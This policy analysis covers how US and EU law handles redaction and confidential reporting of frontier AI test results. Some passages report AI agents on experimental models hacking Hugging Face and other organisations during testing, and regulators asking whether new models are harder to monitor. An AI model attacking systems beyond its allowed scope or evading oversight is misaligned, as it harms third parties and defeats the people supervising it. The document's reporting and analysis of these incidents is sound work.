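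Allowing a company to redact a document is also different from promising that nobody will publish the information. The 1972 pesticide law forbade the EPA to disclose trade secrets it held, whereas a redaction clause only lets a developer leave information out of its own report. Such a clause might not be enough to create a reasonable expectation of confidentiality under *Monsanto*, though it might be under *Philip Morris*.

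The Oregon case is more helpful to the states. Oregon's law tells officials to publish what drugmakers report, but to withhold trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The drugmakers argued that every use of this exception would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit rejected that claim, but a company can still challenge a particular disclosure. Judge Bea, who disagreed with the majority about free speech, joined it on this point. He reasoned that a company could not reasonably expect absolute protection because Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception.

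That reasoning supports Hattingh's proposal to write a public-interest exception into AI laws now. Oregon had never used its exception to publish a claimed trade secret, yet having one helped the state in court. For short-lived test results, Hattingh is probably wrong to expect much harm from the lack of an exception, but adding one would be an easy way to protect a legislature's freedom to act on methods.

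The law may soon change. PhRMA (2026), the drugmakers' association, has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack a reasonable expectation of keeping their trade secrets. In June, the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Law360, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). The answer matters to AI developers, but even a ruling against the drugmakers might not settle where AI developers stand, because their industry attracts plenty of public concern but has not had decades of close regulation.

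### What a federal agency can release

Evidence that a developer gives to a federal agency is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, the statute used in the suit for the White House testing framework. Anyone can request an agency's records, but Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets, along with "commercial or financial information" that it obtained from someone outside government and that is privileged or confidential. M's score may fall into this broader category even if it is not a trade secret, depending largely on what "confidential" means.

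The Supreme Court broadened the meaning of "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores received each year from customers using food stamps. For decades, lower courts had usually required proof that disclosing such information would cause substantial competitive harm. A supermarket trade group challenged that test, and the Court rejected it. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Three justices would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's interests.

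Under the old test, M's developer might have had to explain how a rival would profit from knowing the number 83. Now it can point out that it never publishes such scores and that the agency promised to keep this one private. An official who makes such a promise to persuade a developer to share its evidence makes that evidence harder for the public to obtain. Because the promise resembles the guarantee in *Monsanto*, it may also make it more expensive for a later Congress to publish the evidence.

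Exemption 4 covers only information that the agency obtained from someone else. If CAISI wrote its own 100 tasks and ran them on M, the resulting score would be the government's work. The exemption would not normally protect that score unless releasing it would also reveal something the developer had supplied. Officials might still have other grounds for withholding it, such as national security.

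The exemption allows an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. In practice an agency has little freedom to release a company's secrets, because the Trade Secrets Act applies to official decisions as well as to leaks by individual employees. Congress can lift this restriction by authorising disclosure, as it did for pesticide data in 1978.

### xAI's suit against California

The closest AI case so far concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used, covering 12 topics such as where the data came from, how much there was and whether it included copyrighted material. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague. *xAI's Challenge to California's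 AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the law as "modest on its face" but says the case could still set rules for more demanding laws.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Bernal, a federal trial judge, refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case continues. The judge accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), but xAI's takings claim was too general. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the company stressed the competitive importance of differences between datasets but did not allege that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. A company has to identify its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from what the field already knows.

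This leaves much room for a better-prepared claim. M's developer could identify a particular set of 100 tasks or elicitation procedure and explain what a rival would gain from it, but would struggle to do the same for the score of 83.

xAI came closer to winning on free speech. American courts apply strict scrutiny to many laws that compel speech, and few laws survive it. They are more lenient towards rules on commercial speech, which broadly means information about a product or a transaction. The usual standard there is intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must directly advance a substantial public interest without going further than necessary. An even more lenient standard covers some requirements to state plain, uncontroversial facts.

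Judge Bernal thought the training-data summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI products, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but the company had to show that it was likely to win. It was not yet clear from the record whether California was demanding more disclosure than it needed.

xAI has appealed. Its lawyers and California's argued the case before the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The law remains in force for now, and the trial judge has paused proceedings until the appeal is over. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California answers that it wants only general descriptions and that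 xAI still has not named a specific secret it would have to reveal. At the hearing, Judge Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end, which is a fair question about a law whose list of 12 topics is open-ended.

The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, but a broad ruling on speech could affect many other rules. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if courts adopt xAI's strict reading of the First Amendment and find that AB 2013 violates it. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, instead argues for relaxed review of laws that provide accurate information about commercial products, in a brief described on its *xAI v. Bonta* page (2026).

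Capability evidence is hard to classify under the First Amendment. A model's capability score is a fact about a product, at least once the model is on sale. The case for treating the score as commercial speech is weaker if the model exists only inside the company. A duty to explain why the model is safe enough to release would be more contentious, because it requires a judgment. The Ninth Circuit upheld a similar Oregon requirement that drugmakers explain their price increases, but Judge Bea thought the requirement compelled non-commercial speech and failed strict scrutiny.

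### What governments can still demand

Most of the legal obstacles to compelled disclosure concern publication. A trade secret survives if the company shares it with someone who has a duty to keep it confidential, so a legislature can generally require a developer to give a regulator its tasks, transcripts and methods without destroying their value. The law can also limit how the regulator uses them. Monsanto objected partly because the EPA used its data to assess competitors' products, and the Supreme Court held that this too could be a taking if the government had promised not to do it. An agency that turned one developer's private tasks into an industry-wide test might face the same objection.

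Contracts also complicate disclosure. Martinez, in the *American University Business Law Review*, notes that SB 53 allows redactions only in published documents, which presumably means that reports to the state must be complete. Those reports may contain secrets belonging to data suppliers or outside testers. Confidentiality agreements usually make an exception for disclosures that the law compels, but some disclosures under SB 53 are optional, and making one could breach the agreement. Federal law gives immunity for disclosing a trade secret to officials in confidence only when the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation. Developers can avoid much of this risk by writing better exceptions into their contracts.

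A government can also offer developers a benefit in return for publishing. Hattingh mentions a proposed federal law that would protect AI developers from some liability if they published safety information. Developers could redact trade secrets only if the secrets were "unrelated to the safety of the artificial intelligence product". A developer that wanted to keep its safety methods secret could decline the protection, so a takings claim would be hard to sustain.

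It is less clear whether a state can treat permission to sell a model as the benefit. The Supreme Court narrowed *Monsanto* in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a federal programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The Court held that selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property, and distinguished *Monsanto* because "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides". A state would argue that a model able to break into hardened computer systems is more like a pesticide. That comparison is reasonable for a model like M, but it would be harder to defend for a law that covered every chatbot.

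A state that has no benefit to offer in exchange for a trade secret can still publish it and compensate the owner. Compensation is the usual remedy for a taking, so a court has little reason to block publication if the owner can obtain adequate payment afterwards. Payment would not cure a First Amendment violation, which is one reason xAI's speech claim could do more damage to disclosure laws than its takings claim.

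How much the state would likely owe depends on what it publishes. M's score has little value to a rival, so the state would owe little for it even if a court ruled it a trade secret. Publishing a valuable elicitation method could cost the state a great deal, and few legislatures would want to take that risk. The pesticide law reduces the cost by giving a company ten years of exclusive use of data on new active ingredients and by making competitors offer to pay for using certain other data. It also forbids the EPA to give the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. This lets members of the public examine safety evidence while keeping it from many of the firms most able to exploit it.

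## Redaction clauses in the California and New York frontier AI laws

California and New York avoid most of the constitutional problems with forced publication by letting AI developers redact their trade secrets. The developer decides what to redact, and neither state's law assigns an official to check. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which copies much of SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

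### What California requires developers to publish

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Section 22757.12 requires these companies to publish a frontier AI framework and a transparency report (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

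The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it defines and assesses capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from using its models internally. The company sets the thresholds itself. It must follow its framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a commitment quietly.

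A developer must publish the transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer can meet these requirements with a system card that contains all this information.

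Developers only have to publish summaries, so they have wide discretion over how much detail to include. The developer of the hypothetical model M could report that M crossed the company's threshold for serious cyber risk and leave out its score of 83. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra contains far more detail, but SB 53 only encourages developers to match industry best practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

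SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal testing contract barred a developer from publishing a test result, the developer might not have to summarise it.

### California's redaction clause

Subdivision (f) lets a developer redact whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, but only as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

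SB 53 has no procedure for checking whether a redaction is justified. The developer does not file the full text with the state, no official has to review it, and no agency can order the developer to restore a passage. Members of the public have no right to request a review. The law does not define "trade secret". Hattingh compared four state bills in 2025 and found that California's was the only one that did not let the attorney general ask for the unredacted document.

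The attorney general still has an indirect way to challenge a redaction. A large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, so the attorney general could sue on the ground that a redaction was not necessary, and a court would decide. The office also has general powers to demand documents. It used them in September 2026 to subpoena OpenAI in an investigation of incidents involving the company's models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Because of the five-year rule, the unredacted text should still exist when a subpoena arrives.

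But the attorney general first needs a reason to be suspicious, and a blacked-out paragraph with a one-line justification offers little. ARI, an advocacy group, makes this complaint about the whole law in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Whistleblowers are probably the most useful of these for checking redactions. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and some of them will know whether the stated reason for a redaction was honest.

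Developers can often avoid the clause by leaving information out from the start, because they only have to flag passages that they remove. If M's developer writes a ten-page account of its tests and blacks out six pages, readers can see how much is missing, but if it writes a four-page summary instead, they may not realise that anything has been left out.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 partly fills the gap by barring frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks.

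M's developer can therefore omit the score of 83, but it cannot claim that M showed no significant hacking ability. It might also break the rule if it redacted the 83, published M's score of 6 with safeguards on, and called the 6 a measure of what M can do. The number would be correct, but the description would mislead readers. A developer that cites public safety to hide an embarrassing result is arguably also making a misleading statement about how it manages risk, although a court would have to settle that.

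The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Smaller frontier developers must obey it but face no penalty under SB 53 if they don't. The ban has the same practical weakness as the redaction clause, because outsiders can rarely show that a statement is false without the evidence that the developer withheld. It probably mainly affects what companies are willing to write, since their lawyers know that the company must keep the unredacted text for five years.

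### How a whole test method can disappear

Hattingh's example of a test that rivals could copy if they knew its basic premise shows how much a developer can lawfully redact. Suppose M's developer normally spends six weeks running its 100 hacking tasks, then discovers that ten very short puzzles, which take a day, predict the result. A rival that learned this could build its own version fairly quickly.

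The framework must describe how the developer assesses its thresholds, so it should cover the new method. The developer also has a strong claim that the method is a trade secret, because a company that can test every interim version of a model in a day can improve its models faster. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect the secret. Normally it could remove the details and leave an outline, but here the outline would reveal the secret, so the developer can remove the entire description.

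The duty to explain the redaction is weaker for the same reason. The developer could probably meet it by stating that it has withheld, as a trade secret, its method for estimating a model's cyber ability. Readers would learn that the company uses a proprietary test and acts on the results.

Now suppose the method underestimates models that make slow progress over many hours, and so predicts that M would solve 61 of the 100 tasks. The developer believes this prediction and publishes it. The statement is false, but the ban does not apply because the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. An outside researcher who knew the premise might have suspected the flaw and asked for a check against the full set of tasks, but the redaction removed that chance.

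### New York's two versions

New York first adopted a law that gave officials much better access. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed and replaced the original provisions. Since the original was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, it may technically have been in force for about a week in March.

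The December text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to publish a "safety and security protocol" with "appropriate redactions". The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for the same document with only the redactions that federal law required, so developers could withhold trade secrets from the public but not from these officials. Developers also had to keep records of their tests detailed enough for third parties to repeat them, but the law did not give third parties a right to see the records.

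The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, removed the officials' right of access and the duty to keep such detailed test records. It also added California's redaction clause almost word for word. The clause improved on the text that Hochul signed in December in one respect, by requiring developers to describe and justify their redactions. Hattingh writes that all four state bills included this requirement, but the December text does not.

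| | California | New York, signed December 2025 | New York from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law | Trade secrets, public safety, privacy of employees and customers, information that law keeps confidential or controls | Same as California |
| Duty to describe and justify redactions | Yes, as far as the reason for the redaction allows | No | Same as California |
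| How long the developer keeps the full text | Five years | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Five years |
| Officials with a specific right to the unredacted document | None | Attorney general and homeland security division, on request | None, unless the new state office creates one |
| Test records that allow others to repeat the tests | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Ban on misleading the public | Materially false or misleading statements, with a good-faith exception | Statements and omissions, if the developer acts knowingly | Same as California |
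| Maximum penalty for breaking these rules | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The loss of the word "omissions" matters because the easiest way for a developer to avoid redacting information is to leave it out. An omission may still make a published statement misleading, but the attorney general would have to identify that statement.

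The two states' frameworks differ slightly in wording, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. If regulators enforce this difference, M's developer will find it harder to leave its method out of the New York framework and will have to redact it openly. New York's law does less to encourage tips from insiders because, as Davis Polk notes, it has no whistleblower protections.

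New York may also be able to restore, without a new law, much of the access to unredacted frameworks that the December text gave officials. The amendment creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations, and it lets the office consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. It does not specify whether developers would have to submit the unredacted version. Unless the office requires that, a New York official who doubts a redaction will be in much the same position as one in California.

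Law firm summaries of these changes are not always reliable. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of requirements includes an annual independent audit, which appears in neither the December text nor the amendment.

### Hattingh's two amendments

One of the two changes Hattingh proposes to laws of this kind is a public-interest limit on trade-secret redactions. A developer could not redact a trade secret if people needed the information to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Legislators could add fixed categories, for instance by always exempting model weights from disclosure and always requiring the descriptions of testing techniques that readers need to judge whether the tests are adequate.

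Under this rule, M's developer would probably have to reveal that its test relies on short puzzles. The developer might avoid this by, for example, publishing a comparison between the method's predictions and full test results for earlier models. That would let outsiders see how often the method was wrong without telling rivals how it works.

Under the other change, a developer would send its redactions and the reasons for them to the attorney general, who could object to a claim of trade secrecy. The developer could then defend the claim or suggest a different disclosure before publishing a revised version. Legislators could make this review optional or compulsory, decide how strong the developer's justification must be, or assign the review to an independent body.

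Hattingh considers the public-interest limit more important than the review, partly because it affects what developers come to expect. But the review would probably do more good in practice. Without a review, each developer would decide for itself whether the public needed to know its secrets, and Hattingh accepts that the limit might then make little difference to what companies redact.

Both proposals also concern only trade secrets. A developer whose trade secret claim was rejected could redact the same passage on public safety or cybersecurity grounds, which would often sound plausible for a test of hacking ability. To be of much use, a review would therefore have to cover every ground for redaction.

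Cost is a common objection to such reviews. Hattingh expects the burden on developers to be small, because the public-interest limit matters only when a company itself concludes that a secret is essential to informing the public, that it has no other way to inform them and that no other ground for redaction applies. The burden on the state would be larger, since its reviewers would need to understand how the tests work. However, few companies have both a model above the compute threshold and revenue above $500 million, so reviewers would receive far fewer documents than Oregon did under its drug-price law.

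Timing may be a bigger problem than cost. Reviewing redactions before a model's release could delay the release, but a later review could still be unfinished when the model becomes outdated. Frameworks change more slowly than models, so reviewing redactions would work better for frameworks than for transparency reports.

Developers could also object that a copy of their secrets held in a government office could be stolen. California already requires its emergency services office to restrict confidential reports on internal use of models to staff who need to see them, and it could apply the same rule to unredacted frameworks. Both states exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests, but neither exemption mentions unredacted frameworks, so legislators would also have to add them. Alternatively, reviewers could read disputed passages at the company's offices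 without taking a copy.

The takings objection applies mainly to the public-interest limit, and a state could weaken it by applying the limit only to future documents. A less obvious risk is that developers would keep their best tests out of their frameworks. If M's developer expected to have to disclose its puzzles, it could reserve them for product development and use a slower, well-known test to decide whether M had crossed a threshold. The public would then get a full description of a test that the developer considered second best. This might still be better than a redacted page, since outsiders could check the test that determined what the company did.

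### How federal law handles secret chemicals

Hattingh notes that companies already have to defend secrecy claims about hazardous chemicals under federal law, and that members of the public can petition for a challenge. Under one such law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, businesses must report hazardous chemicals that they store or release, but they can withhold a chemical's specific identity as a trade secret. The public version of the report must still name the general class of chemical.

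The company also has to give the EPA the chemical's identity and explain why it is secret. It must show that it has protected the information, that no other law requires its disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals could not easily identify the chemical by reverse engineering. SB 53 does not require a comparable showing.

Anyone can then petition the EPA to disclose the identity, and the agency can open a review on its own initiative. It has 30 days to decide whether the company's explanation would justify secrecy if it were true. If so, the company has 30 days to supply evidence, and the EPA then decides whether the claim is valid. Either side can challenge an unfavourable decision in court. The 1986 law set a penalty of $25,000 for a frivolous claim. Health professionals who need the identity to treat a patient can obtain it but must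 keep it confidential.

This procedure keeps costs down because the EPA does not have to investigate every claim. It also makes a company commit to its reasons before anyone challenges them. A state could use the same approach for AI by having developers file their full frameworks and reviewing a redaction only when the attorney general or a petitioner questioned it. It could also require developers to replace each redacted passage with a general description, comparable to the general class of a chemical, that gives details such as the type of test, the hours testers spent on it and how they checked that it worked.

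Requests for test methods would be harder to judge than requests for chemical identities, however. A chemical's identity is a single fact, so a petitioner knows exactly what is missing. The description of M's test might run to several pages, and a researcher who had seen none of it would struggle to explain why the public needed it. Reviewers would also have to decide how much of the method to release, whereas the EPA only decides whether to release a name.

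### Complaints and enforcement in 2026

Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that companies were unsure how to protect their trade secrets under SB 53 before it took effect. Yet no dispute over a redaction appears to have become public during the law's first eleven months. The known complaints concern broken promises and missing documents.

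The first complaint came in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". In September, after the release of the Astra models, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in another complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither complaint appears to have led to a penalty.

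Outsiders could make the September complaint because anyone can compare a company's promises with what it has published. If OpenAI had published the assessments but redacted too much, outsiders would have found that much harder to show.

In a more serious incident in July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for incident reports. OpenAI also did not owe a transparency report on models it had not yet released. It later asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

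Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public by assuring it that experiments were run under strict control and constant oversight. SB 53's ban is meant to deter statements like these, but the first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so the case could still involve SB 53.

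*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. If that is true, a subpoena may be a slow way to find out what a company has redacted. The state was investigating a known attack with an identified victim in that case, and it would usually have much less evidence when questioning a redaction.

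## Confidential reporting to regulators in the European Union and the American states

The redaction clauses in California and New York apply to public documents. Developers also send regulators confidential reports, which can contain evidence that no company would publish. The EU asks for much more in these reports than either state does. If the developer of model M signs the EU's code of practice, the AI Office should receive the score of 83 and an account of how testers obtained it, while officials in California may see only a summary.

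### What goes into an EU Model Report

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' risks, but it leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out that detail. Companies can comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), so a company that has not signed the code does not have to report to the AI Office in the form the code sets out.

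Signatories must write a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market.

| Subject | What the signatory must provide |
|---|---|
| The model | A high-level description of its architecture, abilities, training method and data, its expected uses, the versions on offer, and how it should behave, including its system prompt |
| The decision to go ahead | A detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, with safety margins, the foreseeable conditions that would undermine it, and any influence outsiders had |
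| Risk analysis | How the company identified and modelled each risk, its estimates, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's full ability drawn out |
| Evaluations | All relevant results, the tests and tasks, the scoring, the elicitation methods and any comparison with humans |
| Raw samples | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
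| Testers' access | The access and resources that internal and external evaluators received |
| Safeguards | Every safety and security measure, with the limitations of the safety measures |
| Outside reports | Any available reports by external evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for using no external evaluator |
| Plans | How the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how later versions may differ |
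| Wider changes | Developments that affect risk management generally, such as a new architecture or reasoning that humans find harder to read |

M's report would therefore include the 83 and the 6. It would also describe the 100 tasks and the prompts and tools testers used, which is most of what an expert would need to judge whether 83 was too low. The random samples are especially useful because the developer can't pick its most reassuring transcripts. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample if five are not enough. However, the developer draws the samples itself, and the report would describe the tasks rather than reproduce them.

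The code also requires signatories to provide outside testers' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a restrictive testing contract could keep a critical report out of the file. The AI Office could still ask for the developer's own records. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards ready for such requests, and retain them for at least ten years after release.

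### Deadlines and the public summary

The signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It may redact the report only if national security laws that bind the company require it to. It may not redact the report to protect trade secrets, but an American developer could redact a result that the US government had classified.

A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The company must then supply, without delay, an interim report containing its reasons for going ahead and the wider changes listed in the table. M could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office saw its test results. Even a report delivered on time may arrive on release day, so the code does not guarantee officials time to read it before the release.

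Later changes, such as new tools for M or a serious incident, can trigger an update. A signatory must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed, will be replaced by a stronger one within a month, or qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The company has five business days to share a confirmed update. The same limit applies to its frontier AI framework, which the AI Office receives unredacted. Officials in California and New York have no comparable right.

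The code's publication requirements are much looser. Signatories must publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove material to keep safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. A published Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. A signatory does not have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer, and it can keep its framework private if all its models qualify.

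The publication rule sets no deadline and does not specify who decides whether a summary is necessary. In practice, the company will usually decide first. Unlike a Californian official, the AI Office can compare a published summary with the full text, so it could notice if M's developer published the 6 and left out the 83.

### Confidentiality and requests for documents

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and investigations. They may request only strictly necessary data, and must secure it against intruders and delete it when they no longer need it. Samwald and colleagues confirm that this article covers whatever signatories send the AI Office.

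Article 78 still lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission can also share confidential material with regulators outside the EU under agreements that adequately protect it. The AI Office could in principle alert a foreign government to a weakness in M without telling the public.

EU citizens and residents can ask the Commission for documents under Regulation 1049/2001, including documents that companies have sent it. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. If it is unclear whether an exception applies to a company's document, the Commission normally consults the company. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

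How this would work for a Model Report depends on which line of court decisions applies. EU courts have let the Commission presume that whole files from merger, cartel and state-aid investigations are confidential, without examining each document. But in *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), the Court of Justice rejected such a presumption for a clinical study report that a drug company had submitted to get a medicine approved. The company had to explain how disclosing particular passages would harm it, and it failed to do so.

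A Model Report that a developer files at release resembles the clinical study, since both give a company's evidence that its product is acceptably safe. Answers to an AI Office investigation are more like a cartel file. A journalist might therefore have some chance of obtaining M's score from the Model Report, but very little chance of obtaining the transcripts, because the public-security exception has no public-interest override. The AI Office would probably argue that its supervision of M counts as a continuing investigation, which would protect both the score and the transcripts.

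### The AI Office's powers and their use since August 2026

The Commission, acting mainly through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code.

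Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also require safeguards if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. A company that fails to cooperate or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

With these powers, the Commission could base an enforceable decision on a confidential score. Suppose M's developer reports a score of 61 instead of 83. The AI Office could ask for more transcripts, notice that the testers gave M very little time, and have its own experts rerun the tasks. If they confirmed 83, the Commission could order stronger safeguards without publishing the tasks. The developer could challenge the order in the EU's courts.

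So far the Commission has only requested information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of the most powerful models extra questions about their risk duties. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name the companies when she spoke to reporters.

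OpenAI and Anthropic have since received more attention because their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

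Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as answering that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. There is no sign yet that the AI Office has formally evaluated a model under Article 92 or that the Commission has ordered a measure under Article 93.

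The Act exempts research, which may limit what the AI Office can demand, since both companies' incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. If the experts are right, the AI Office cannot demand some of the most important evidence, however well it keeps secrets.

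### Incident reports in the EU

The code sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns of the model's involvement. The initial report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. A root cause analysis is not required until the final report, which is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

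OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to an earlier report linked by Euractiv. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the members of the European Parliament who steered the Act into law, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post or if officials did not pass it on to Parliament.

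OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident known as "RubyGems". The Commission confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), adding that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company must report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

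### What California receives

California's SB 53 covers the risk from models that a company uses but does not sell, which EU Model Reports can miss. Every three months, large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule.

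If M's developer used M for six months before releasing it, California could learn of the danger before the AI Office received a Model Report. But the developer has to send only a summary. It could write that M had crossed the company's threshold for cyber risk and that access was limited to 40 engineers, without mentioning the 83 or describing the tasks. The emergency services office has no specific power to demand the full assessment or test M.

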